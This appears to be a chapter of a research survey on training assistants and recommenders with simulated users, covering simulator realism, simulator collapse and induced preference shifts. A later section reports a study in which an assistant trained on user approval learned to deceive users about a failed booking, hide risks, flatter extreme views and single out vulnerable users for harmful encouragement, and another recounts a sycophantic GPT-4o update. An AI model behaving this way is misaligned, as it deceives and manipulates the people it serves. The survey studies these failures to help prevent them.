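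Opus 5.5 pushes back about twice as often as real users but, like them, does so more often after the assistant disagrees. Luna pushes back equally often whether the assistant agrees or disagrees, apparently because it checks the facts instead of defending the user's view. When the assistant agreed with a false claim, Luna disputed it 58.1% of the time, even though its own character had just made the claim. Real users did so 12.2% of the time. On a smaller set of conversations, Huang told Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown, and the rate at which it disputed such claims fell from 56.6% to 41.3%.

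## Do assistants trained with more realistic simulated users serve real users better?

An unrealistic simulated user can still train an assistant well. To measure how much realism matters, researchers have to train assistants with different simulated users and then test them with people. Suh and colleagues did this in May 2026, changing only the user simulator and keeping the starting assistant, reward and learning algorithm the same.

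### One assistant, four simulated users

The starting assistant was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters. In each training conversation, it talked for up to five turns with a simulated user who had a goal, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely. Two language models scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the average score was the assistant's reward. The judges were given the user's goal, which the assistant had to infer from the messages.

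The goals came from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. All four simulated users started from the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Three were role-players. The simplest was prompted to act as a human user and not to be too detailed, the second took over after a real user's opening message, and the third had a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user. For the fourth simulated user, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the users' side of WildChat, so it learned to predict what real users wrote next.

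The first comparison of the trained assistants used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations held out from training. The assistant writes the next reply in each conversation, and other language models check that reply against a list of about 11 requirements.

| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1% | – |
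| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with a real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fitted to real users | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Assistants trained with more realistic role-players performed better, although the last two were too close to separate. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator performed best. But in each WildBench task, the assistant writes only one reply, in a conversation that a different assistant handled until then.

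### What 283 people preferred

To test the assistants with people, Suh and colleagues recruited 283 participants online to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. At every turn, participants saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued from there. The researchers collected at least 450 choices for each pair of assistants.

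The assistant trained with the basic role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so its training made no detectable difference. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the role-player (53.4% to 61.1%).

Both training runs had looked successful when each assistant was scored with its own simulated user. On a scale of 0 to 100, the first assistant's score rose from 68.5 before training to 88.5 after, and the second's rose from 60.9 to 82.5. A developer who saw only these scores would have expected people to like both assistants.

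Participants often described the assistant trained with the fitted simulator as more personal and natural, though some found it too long or too literary. Participants liked the other trained assistant's complete drafts but often found it stiff and heavy on bullet points.

The study shows that the choice of simulator can matter to people, but it compared the fitted simulator only with the weakest role-player. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator beat the one trained with that role-player 63.9% of the time and the one trained with the persona role-player 58.5% of the time. If its lead over the persona-trained assistant shrank with people in the same proportion as its lead over the other assistant, it would win about 54% or 55% of comparisons, which a study of this size could barely detect. Adding personas to a prompt might therefore provide a good part of the benefit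 without any fine-tuning.

Suh and colleagues also trained only one assistant with each simulator, so the confidence intervals reflect variation between participants but not between training runs. Their other experiments make luck in training a less likely explanation. They tried three sizes of the fitted simulator and five versions of the role-player, and every assistant trained with a fitted simulator met more WildBench requirements than every assistant trained with a role-player.

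In the side-by-side design, the conversation continued from the reply that the participant preferred, so a bad reply dropped out before it could cause problems later. The study therefore measured which replies people liked, and it may understate how much two assistants would differ if each conducted a whole conversation alone.

### The effect of the task and of simulator size

The writing tasks probably favoured the fitted simulator. On WildBench, its advantage over the basic role-player was 12.9 percentage points for creative writing, 11.8 for role-playing and 10.2 for editing. The difference was not statistically significant for maths or for coding and debugging. Suh and colleagues suggest that these tasks tend to have a correct answer, so success depends mostly on how well the assistant solves problems. Nobody in the human study did maths or programming, so the 58.1% may not apply to those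 tasks.

Making the simulator larger helped only when it had learned from real users. Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the persona role-player with two newer models, one of similar size and one more than twice as large. Assistants trained with these met 57.5% and 59.2% of requirements, compared with 57.7% for the assistant trained with the original, and none of the differences was significant. Assistants trained with simulators fitted to real users met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of requirements when the simulators had 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The difference between 7 and 14 billion was not significant, but the assistant trained with the 32-billion simulator beat the one trained with the 14-billion simulator 56.8% of the time.

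Suh and colleagues think larger fitted models capture real users' messages better, while stronger role-players mainly write more fluently. Their measurements support the first claim, since larger fitted models predicted unseen user messages more accurately.

It is less clear that realism itself causes the benefit. The fitted simulator is also harder for the assistant to work with, because it withholds information and asks ambiguous questions. As with the simulated human in Overcooked, training with it may help because it gives the assistant more varied practice, not because it resembles people. Researchers could test this by comparing the fitted simulator with one that is equally difficult and varied but deliberately unrealistic.

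### Testing against unfamiliar simulators

Since trials with people are expensive, Suh and colleagues also ran a cheaper check, pairing each trained assistant with simulated users that were absent from its training. One was a second simulator, fitted to WildChat conversations from a different period and with different assistants. The table shows average scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for four of the assistants.

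| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with persona role-player | Trained with fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Persona role-player | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fitted simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulated users are easier to please than others. The three trained assistants score almost the same when tested with the basic role-player. But when tested with either fitted simulator, the assistant trained with the basic role-player scores about 10 points below the best one.

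The gap between assistants can also grow during a conversation. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the fitted simulator to the one trained with the second role-player, which starts from a real message. When the fitted simulator played the user, both assistants did worse in longer conversations, but the one trained with the role-player declined faster. When the role-player played the user, the gap stayed about the same. The faster decline fits the theory that errors compound over turns, and it means a short test can miss part of the gap.

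Suh and colleagues propose testing with unfamiliar simulators as a practical substitute for testing with people. This method ranks the three assistants that people tried in a plausible order. But it greatly overstates the benefit of training with the basic role-player, which is 12 points with either fitted simulator and undetectable with people. The assistant may have learned what the judge models score highly, since the same models appear to supply both the training reward and the test scores. If an assistant's gain vanishes with an unfamiliar simulated user, that is a good reason to reject it, but a gain that survives still needs to be tested with people.

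### Simulator collapse

Language models playing users also tend to respond in the same few ways. In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) call it *simulator collapse* when an assistant learns narrow strategies that exploit the simulated user's one dominant way of behaving. They report that such an assistant does poorly with unseen simulators and with real users.

Suppose an assistant can either ask whether the user wants a formal or a casual letter, or write a casual one without asking. The right tone adds 1 to the reward and asking subtracts 0.1. If 60% of real users want a casual letter, guessing gets an average reward of 0.6 and asking gets 0.9. But if the simulated user wants a casual letter 95% of the time, guessing gets 0.95 in training, so the assistant learns to stop asking. Wanting a casual letter is realistic for any one person, but the simulated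 user wants one too often.

One remedy is to train against several different simulators. If a second simulated user wants a casual letter only half the time, guessing earns an average of 0.725 across the two, and asking becomes the better choice. But adding five more simulated users who all want casual letters at least 95% of the time would not help, just as an ensemble of models doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

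Another remedy is to keep training the simulated user along with the assistant, so that it doesn't keep one fixed pattern that the assistant can exploit. But the simulated user then needs a suitable reward. Rewarding it more when the conversation succeeds may make it even easier to please, while rewarding it more when the assistant fails may make it impossible to satisfy. With either reward, training also needs something that keeps the simulated user's behaviour close to that of real people.

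Prompting for different personas may not provide enough variety. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that models trained as assistants write in a similar, assistant-like way even when their prompts describe different people. It argues for starting from base models, which have not had assistant training. But Suh and colleagues' fitted simulator produced good results starting from an assistant model, so a base model isn't strictly necessary.

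### A simulated user that made the assistant worse

Wang and colleagues, whose theorems were discussed earlier, also compared assistants trained in different ways. They started from Gemma-3-4B-IT and used two tasks. In one, the assistant helped a user edit a document and received a final BLEU score, which measures how closely the wording matches a target text. In the other, it guided a student to the answer to a maths problem. Neither task needed a judge model to compute the reward at the end of a conversation.

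| Training | Editing score | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed conversation logs | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Prompted simulated user | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulated user | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the prompted user made the assistant clearly worse at editing than no training. The assistant also became wordier, using about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) per editing conversation instead of 2,470. Wang and colleagues report that prompted users are too agreeable and often give away the solution, which lets an assistant earn a high reward without learning to find out what the user wants. An objective reward evidently doesn't prevent this, because the simulated user still determines how the assistant reaches the final document.

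Most of the other differences are uncertain. The fine-tuned user's advantages over fixed logs in editing and over the prompted user in maths are small compared with the variation across three runs.

The fine-tuned user's realism is also uncertain. It was fine-tuned on conversations in which a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user, although Wang and colleagues describe this as aligning the simulator with human behaviour. The experiment shows that a small simulator can benefit from imitating a larger one. Since no people tried the assistants, it doesn't show whether the imitation made the simulator more like real users.

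### New ways to train simulated users

By autumn 2026, researchers were doing more than predicting a user's next message. Phan and colleagues at Meta built MIMESIS, and *TRACER* came from the video company Kuaishou and Peking University. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) introduced UserLM-2.0 in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users that also rate the assistant in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*.

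| Simulator | What it learns to do | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| MIMESIS | Perform varied simulation tasks and show 13 realistic behaviours | Simulator compared with human conversations |
| *TRACER* | Match how a customer's interest develops and ends | Human judges tried to spot the simulator |
| UserLM-2.0 | Convey the whole goal, stop at the right time and sound human | Simulator compared with human conversations |
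| Simulator with ratings | Predict the next message and a hidden rating of the assistant | Ratings compared with people's ratings |

These comparisons evaluate the simulated users, whereas Suh and colleagues tested the trained assistants. A simulator's better score is encouraging but doesn't establish that people will prefer the assistant trained with it.

UserLM-2.0 addresses a weakness of simulators that learn only from logs, which is that they wander off the task or stop too early. Its reward is

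reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the goal's parts that the simulated user conveys. Termination rewards the simulated user for ending the conversation once it has conveyed every part and penalises it for ending earlier. Naturalness is 1 if a detector, a small model trained to tell real users from simulated ones, classifies the conversation as real.

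The simulated user can learn to fool the detector without becoming more natural. In early experiments, a simulator trained against a fixed detector reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing longer messages over fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrain the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations.

They also tried fixed detectors and language models as judges of naturalness, but these measured realism so poorly that using them was worse than leaving naturalness out of the reward. Only 11% to 25% of the resulting conversations passed a naturalness test, compared with 42% when naturalness was left out. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* similarly cites work in which training on a judge's score made real people's responses less likely under the model.

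With the retrained detector, 71.8% of conversations passed, and 46.2% met all the requirements for a valid conversation, compared with 80.2% of conversations with real users. However, a conversation passes if any one of three detectors classifies it as real. After reinforcement learning, the simulator was better at the task, but the strictest detector, trained specifically on UserLM-2.0's output, gave its conversations an average probability of 9.4% of being real, down from 25.3%.

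The fitted simulator of Suh and colleagues produced valid conversations only 14.1% of the time on the same test, yet training with it gave people a better assistant. A simulated user evidently doesn't have to stay on task reliably to be useful, at least for open-ended writing. UserLM-2.0 might produce even better assistants, but Gul and colleagues evaluated only the simulator, not assistants trained with it.

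*TRACER* trains a simulated customer to match how real customers' interest changes over a whole conversation. It uses a language model to score the customer's interest at every turn of real customer-service conversations, then rewards the simulated customer for reaching the same final score by a similar route. The pace can differ. If a real customer's interest goes 1, 2, 3 and the simulated customer's goes 1, 1, 2, 3, the routes match, apart from a small penalty for the extra turn. Because the language model infers the scores from the text, the simulated customer learns to reproduce apparent interest. *TRACER* uses the simulator to compare marketing assistants and finds that better replies did not necessarily persuade more simulated customers to leave their contact details.

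For MIMESIS, Phan and colleagues identified 13 behaviours from conversations in which real users had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. The behaviours include keeping a requirement hidden, gradually changing the request and not answering a clarifying question properly. In one part of its training, the simulator is rewarded for showing a chosen behaviour naturally and at a sensible moment. This teaches it how to be difficult, but the reward doesn't depend on how often real users are difficult in each way, so the simulator could still get those frequencies wrong, which is the kind of error that mattered in the example of the letter.

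Phan and colleagues then trained agents with either MIMESIS or GPT-5.5 as the user, and tested them with nine other simulated users in eight environments. The agents trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5. The gain ranged from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Using the simulated user's private thoughts to coach the agent during training raised the average to 31.1. This test is broader than the one by Suh and colleagues, and four of the nine simulators were purpose-built user models rather than general assistants. But it shares the limitation that the gain with people could be much smaller.

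The simulator of Naous and colleagues writes a hidden assessment before each message, including a rating of the assistant from 1 to 5. This rating can serve as the reward, which removes the need for a separate judge and cuts computation by more than half. The simulator learned from ratings produced by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are a model's guesses at what users thought. On 909 conversations rated by people, the smallest simulator's ratings correlated at 0.38 with the human ratings, compared with 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size. For the largest version, the advantage over prompting was too small to be reliable.

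Their assistants provide a useful comparison with the results of Suh and colleagues. Both groups trained small Qwen2.5 assistants and used WildBench, but Naous and colleagues found a much smaller effect of the simulator:

| Simulated user | Source of reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Judge model | 39.8% |
| Prompted | Its own rating | 40.5% |
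| Fitted, no ratings | Judge model | 40.6% |
| Fitted, with ratings | Judge model | 41.1% |
| Fitted, with ratings | Its own rating | 41.4% |

Training itself added at least 11 points, but replacing the prompted user with an ordinary fitted one added less than 1. In the closest comparison from Suh and colleagues, where the role-player also started from a real message, the same change added 4.9. Naous and colleagues consider the two sets of findings consistent. Both show a gain, but the difference in size suggests that the benefit depends on details such as the assistant, the size of the simulator or whether the reward comes after every turn. The assistant had only 1.5 billion parameters and the simulators 4 billion. Naous and colleagues didn't test the trained assistants with people.

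Using the simulated user as the judge also makes its biases matter more. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that deliberately introduced faults into simulated users, including more favourable feedback for a selected agent. This bias changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of three existing sets of tests for simulators detected it. A simulator that favours a certain style of reply could pass such tests and still push an assistant towards that style.

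### Do users of old assistants resemble users of new ones?

Suh and colleagues fitted their simulator to conversations people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Today's users may respond differently because their assistants give different replies. The simulator can still respond appropriately to a better assistant if it has learned how people respond to good and bad replies.

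*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) explains how a common training method makes simulated users react wrongly to a new assistant. Developers often label each recorded conversation after it has ended, for example as one with a frustrated user, and train the simulator to act out the label. But the assistant in the recording may have caused the frustration with unhelpful replies. The simulated user will then get frustrated with a new assistant even if all its replies are good.

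They give an example in which an assistant can recommend one of two products. Customers buy the first 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the second 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its logged conversations ended in a purchase. If the simulator first randomly sets whether the customer will buy, at the rate in the log, and then generates messages to match, half of the simulated customers buy whatever the assistant recommends. A new assistant that always recommends the first product would sell to 80% of real customers, but the simulator would still predict 50%.

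Suh, Naous and Gul and their colleagues give their simulated users goals that language models extracted from recorded conversations, so those goals may have a milder form of this problem. Suppose someone in 2023 wanted a chart, learned that the chatbot couldn't draw one and settled for a table. A summary of that conversation might list the table as the goal, and a simulated user given that goal would never ask a new assistant for the chart.

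Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three remedies. Developers can limit the labels to those fixed before the conversation, such as how patient the user is. They can also have the simulator update the user's mood at each turn based on the conversation so far, or tell it which assistant it is talking to. Tennenholtz and colleagues report that simulators built on these principles worked well with unfamiliar assistants in tests on two sets of conversations.

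The theory assumes that a user's next message depends only on the conversation so far, but real users also remember earlier conversations. Someone whose old assistant invented references may check every one, while someone who has used a reliable assistant for months may check none, even if both see the same reply. A log of separate conversations doesn't show this difference.

The best evidence that old data can still be useful comes from Suh and colleagues' tests with a second fitted simulator. The assistant trained on the 2023–24 simulator scored 82.8 in these tests, well ahead of the others, although the second simulator's data came from a different period and different assistants. But both simulators were fitted to users of the same chat service, and people may behave quite differently when they use an assistant for other work. Gemini labelled 14% of the WildChat turns that Naous and colleagues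 examined as criticism of the assistant, whereas users pushed back 44% of the time in a study of coding agents that they cite. The two studies measured this differently, so the comparison shows only that the difference is large.

Another complication is that the assistant changes during training while the simulator usually stays the same. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and continuing them for only a few turns, much as MBPO keeps its rollouts short. This keeps the simulated user close to situations in the data, but the opening turns still come from conversations with an old assistant. They also suggest retraining the simulator as the assistant improves, but this requires new conversations between people and the improved assistant, which developers can't collect until some people have started using it.

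## Does modelling people's responses let a policy exploit them?

The simulated users that developers use to train chat assistants usually keep the same goal throughout a conversation. Real people may come to want something different because of what the policy shows or tells them, a change called an *induced preference shift*. Developers can't foresee these shifts with a simulator that leaves them out, but a policy trained in a simulator that includes them can learn which changes in people earn the most reward.

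Suppose a video service shows either cookery videos or political outrage. Viewers always click half of the cookery videos. Each outrage video makes a viewer 5 percentage points more likely to click the next outrage video, up to a maximum of 80%. Ann starts with a 55% chance of clicking outrage, and Ben starts at 30%.

If the simulator treats preferences as fixed, the best policy shows Ann only outrage videos, and the simulator predicts 55 clicks per 100 videos. In deployment she clicks on about 79, because her interest reaches 80% after five videos. A developer who tracks only clicks would see a better result than predicted and have little reason to investigate the error.

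The same policy shows Ben cookery and gets 50 clicks. If the developer adds preference shifts to the simulator, it becomes more accurate, but the resulting policy is worse for Ben. The simulator now correctly predicts what will happen to Ann, but training in it also produces a policy that changes Ben's preferences by showing him outrage. Outrage earns fewer clicks from him at first, but its total matches cookery's after nine videos and reaches about 77 after 100.

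The algorithm does this with the same kind of planning it uses to let a tired user rest before the next reminder. The performatively optimal policies discussed earlier have the same problem, because they maximise the return after people have adapted, even if the policy raised that return only by making people easier to please.

Someone could also use such a simulator to manipulate people on purpose. In the thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) rewarded simulated recommenders for shifting users' political beliefs. Sparr presents this as a possible future use and does not claim that anyone does it now.

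### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes modelling a recommender's influence on people's preferences and penalising the policy for using it. The method needs only logs of what the recommender offered and what people chose. But Carroll and colleagues tested it only on simulated users, because checking its estimates requires knowing people's true preferences, which nobody can observe directly.

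In the simulation, a user's preferences are a point on a circle, and most users start near 130 degrees. At each step the recommender offers a selection of items, and the user is more likely to choose items that fit their current preferences. The user then adopts slightly different preferences, a compromise between what they like now and what they expect the recommender to offer. This rule comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their preferences.

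Users near two points on the circle choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Carroll and colleagues included these points to create an incentive to move users toward them. The experiment therefore can't show how often real recommenders have such an incentive.

The method has five steps:

1. Collect logs of what earlier recommenders offered and what users chose. Carroll and colleagues used 10,000 sequences of ten choices each.
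2. Train a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from their history. The logs contain no preferences to learn from, so a formula converts each estimate into a predicted choice, and training compares this with the real choice.
3. Simulate a new recommender by predicting a choice, adding it to the history and repeating.
4. Simulate a recommender that offers items at random, and record how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues call these changes *natural preference shifts* and treat them as a rough guide to how people would change without a recommender.
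5. Train the new recommender in the learned model, with a reward that discourages other shifts.

The reward in step 5 values each chosen item in three ways:

reward = r(current) + ν₁ × r(starting) + ν₂ × r(natural)

Here r(current) is the item's value under the user's current preferences, r(starting) is its value under their original preferences, and r(natural) is its value under the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two terms count, and the experiment weighted all three equally. A policy scores poorly if it changes users' preferences and then recommends items they would like only because of that change.

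The table gives results for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, without the learned model. Short-sighted recommenders maximise immediate reward, while long-term ones plan ahead.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
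| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users to one region of the circle, where they enjoyed items they would originally have valued at about zero. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to their starting and natural preferences. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which is more than the slight loss Carroll and colleagues describe. The penalised recommender's higher total is weaker evidence than it looks, since that recommender was trained to maximise that total.

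The learned model's estimates were less accurate for the unpenalised long-term recommender than for the penalised one. When the unpenalised recommender trained in the learned model, the model estimated its total as 7.17, but the true value was 3.36. The model also scored this recommender's choices as good under natural preferences (1.48) when they were bad (−1.83). For the penalised recommender, the estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. The model still ranked the two correctly, but it underestimated the harm from the policy that had learned to exploit the model. This is the same optimisation problem as in earlier sections, except that here the simulator overestimates how well the policy treats people.

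A penalty also needs suitable weights and baseline. In the video example, if the reward combines only current and starting preferences, the starting ones must count about 1.4 times as much as the current ones before the policy stops shifting Ben's preferences. Adding natural preferences hardly helps him, because random recommendations would also raise his interest in outrage to 80% after about 20 videos.

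### Short-sighted objectives

A simpler option is a short-sighted policy, which is rewarded only for the next click. It never shows Ben outrage, because the first outrage video would get fewer clicks than cookery, but it still shows Ann outrage, and her interest climbs as before. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the short-sighted recommender also pushed users towards one region, though less strongly than the long-term one. A short-sighted policy also cannot hold back now for the person's later benefit, as in the reminder app example.

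Training a policy only on immediate reward doesn't guarantee that it will ignore future reward, either. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrates this with a small game in which cooperating lowers a learner's reward by 0.5 now but raises it by 1 in the next round. A learner that counts only the present reward should never cooperate, and ordinary versions of such learners behaved as expected.

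Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that cooperated in the previous round score higher in the current one, so the procedure copies them. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, although each learner's own reward was still short-term. Some learners failed in this way even without population-based training. Q-learning, a standard value-based method, kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, because a learner that usually repeats its last action can mistake the benefit of past cooperation for a benefit of cooperating now.

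In a simulated news service, recommenders that used population-based training became accurate faster than those that didn't, but they also changed users' interests faster and further. The additional change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. A company could have the same problem without using population-based training. If it tests several short-sighted recommenders for a month each and keeps the one with the most clicks, it may select one that changed its users' tastes in the first week.

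Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment before it could benefit from its earlier actions. This *context swapping* worked well in the small game but not in the news service. Even in the game, up to 20% of actions were still cooperative when the population was small and selection was frequent.

### Giving no credit for changing a person

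Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) let a policy plan ahead but give it no credit for rewards it gains by changing people (*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*). They call part of the state, such as a person's political beliefs, *delicate* if its proper value is hard to specify and deliberate influence could easily harm it. The designer scores each action by the return it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action.

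Their simplest example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. Under the new objective, the agent calculates the value of the short path as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, so the objective lets a policy respond to changes in a person but not profit from causing them.

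The policy therefore calculates Ben's future clicks as if his interest in outrage stayed at 30%, so it shows him cookery. If his friends get him interested in politics and his interest in outrage rises to 60%, the policy will start showing him outrage.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in a version of Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where it reduced the change in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Some change remained because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations shifted their preferences. In the same test, context swapping reduced the shift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommenders more accurate. Removing the incentive to change people makes a system safe only if the changes it causes by accident are harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge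 is hard to prove.

For this calculation, the designer also needs to know how a person would have developed under the default action. For the objective that Farquhar and colleagues propose, experiments alone can reveal this only one step ahead, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions for later effects. In a rough version that freezes preferences at their current value, the designer doesn't have to predict preferences but still has to measure them.

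Treating a state as delicate can also make a system worse at looking after people. In the version of the reminder app where each reminder reduces the reward by only 0.05, the app does better by waiting until a tired user has recovered. If the designer treats tiredness as delicate, the app gets no credit for waiting, so it sends reminders every day and averages a reward of 0.05 a day instead of 0.225. The designer therefore has to let the app plan around tiredness but not, for example, around how dependent the person feels on the app, and real psychological states may not be so easy to separate.

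### Language models that train on users' approval

Chat assistants can learn to exploit users even when the reward covers only one or two turns. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already received safety training and began with mostly acceptable behaviour. After a few rounds, it had learned different tricks in different settings:

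- When people in therapy-style chats wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, it encouraged them.
- When a booking failed, it told the user that it had succeeded, because the user couldn't see the error.
- When people were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks.
- When people asked political questions, it agreed with their views, however extreme.

In the first version of the therapy-style chats, every simulated user rewarded harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users respond this way and gave those users background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

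Such targeting is hard to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of theirs. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference from the original model when vulnerable users were that rare. The simulators discussed earlier that model one average user would leave out this group.

The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such bad weather.

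These users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues gave them the weaknesses that the assistant later exploited. In the setting with harmful choices, they also made users who took the risk have a good experience, which they call unrealistic. The study shows that an assistant can learn through training to find a small group of exploitable users, but not how many real users are exploitable in these ways. Williams and colleagues also point to a concurrent study with human annotators, in which training on people's ratings led language models to convince those people of wrong answers.

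An April 2025 update to GPT-4o provided evidence from real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

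OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI started to reverse it three days later.

The update shows that real users' approval can reward behaviour the developer considers harmful, and that a short trial with real users can miss the problem. It doesn't show that the model changed what people wanted, since they may have liked flattery from the start. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, so the new reward may not have been the main cause.

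In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that people eventually find annoying. But as the example of Ben shows, a long-term reward can also reward a policy for changing what satisfies people. If users come to depend on constant reassurance, their long-term satisfaction may look high.

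### How much do recommenders change real people?

These incentives matter less if recommenders have little influence over people. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. The experiments used a website that resembled YouTube, with real YouTube videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage.

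In three of the experiments, participants started with one video and then chose from four recommendations at a time, watching up to five videos. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the previous video, while for others they were evenly split. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. In the fourth experiment, participants watched assigned sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and Liu and colleagues again found little effect.

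This is good evidence against the idea that half an hour of slanted recommendations radicalises most viewers, but much weaker evidence about small groups. If the slanted recommendations had shifted the attitudes of 2% of participants by a full standard deviation, the average would have moved by only 0.02 standard deviations. That is about as large as the standard error would have been even if all 8,883 people had been in a single experiment with two equal groups. Liu and colleagues note that academic experiments can't reliably detect very small effects.

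The recommendations were also chosen by a fixed rule, not by a policy trained to find the sequence of videos that would change a particular viewer the most. The experiments therefore don't put an upper bound on how much such a policy could change a viewer.

A longer experiment did find changes in opinion. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. The researchers note that earlier experiments on Meta's platforms, which switched the algorithm off, had found no political effects.

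A summary from the University of St.Gallen suggests how both results could be true. The algorithm led people on X to follow new accounts, and they kept following them after it was switched off, so switching it off didn't reverse the effect of switching it on. Opinions on current issues changed, but people's stated party allegiance did not. A simulator of this platform would need to include the accounts each user follows, since the current feed setting alone doesn't determine what the user sees.

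The kind of content may also matter more than its political slant. An expert commented for Science Media Centre Spain on another X experiment, which took place during the 2024 US election. The expert said that changing which political viewpoints people see often does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable short-term effect. A simulator that tracks only whether a post is left-wing or right-wing would miss the effect of animosity.

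Neither result shows that a recommender learned to change people because doing so increased its reward. The X algorithm could have changed opinions as a side effect of showing engaging posts. To establish an incentive, researchers would also need to show that users brought the algorithm more reward than they would have if their opinions had not changed.

### Which preference shifts are bad?

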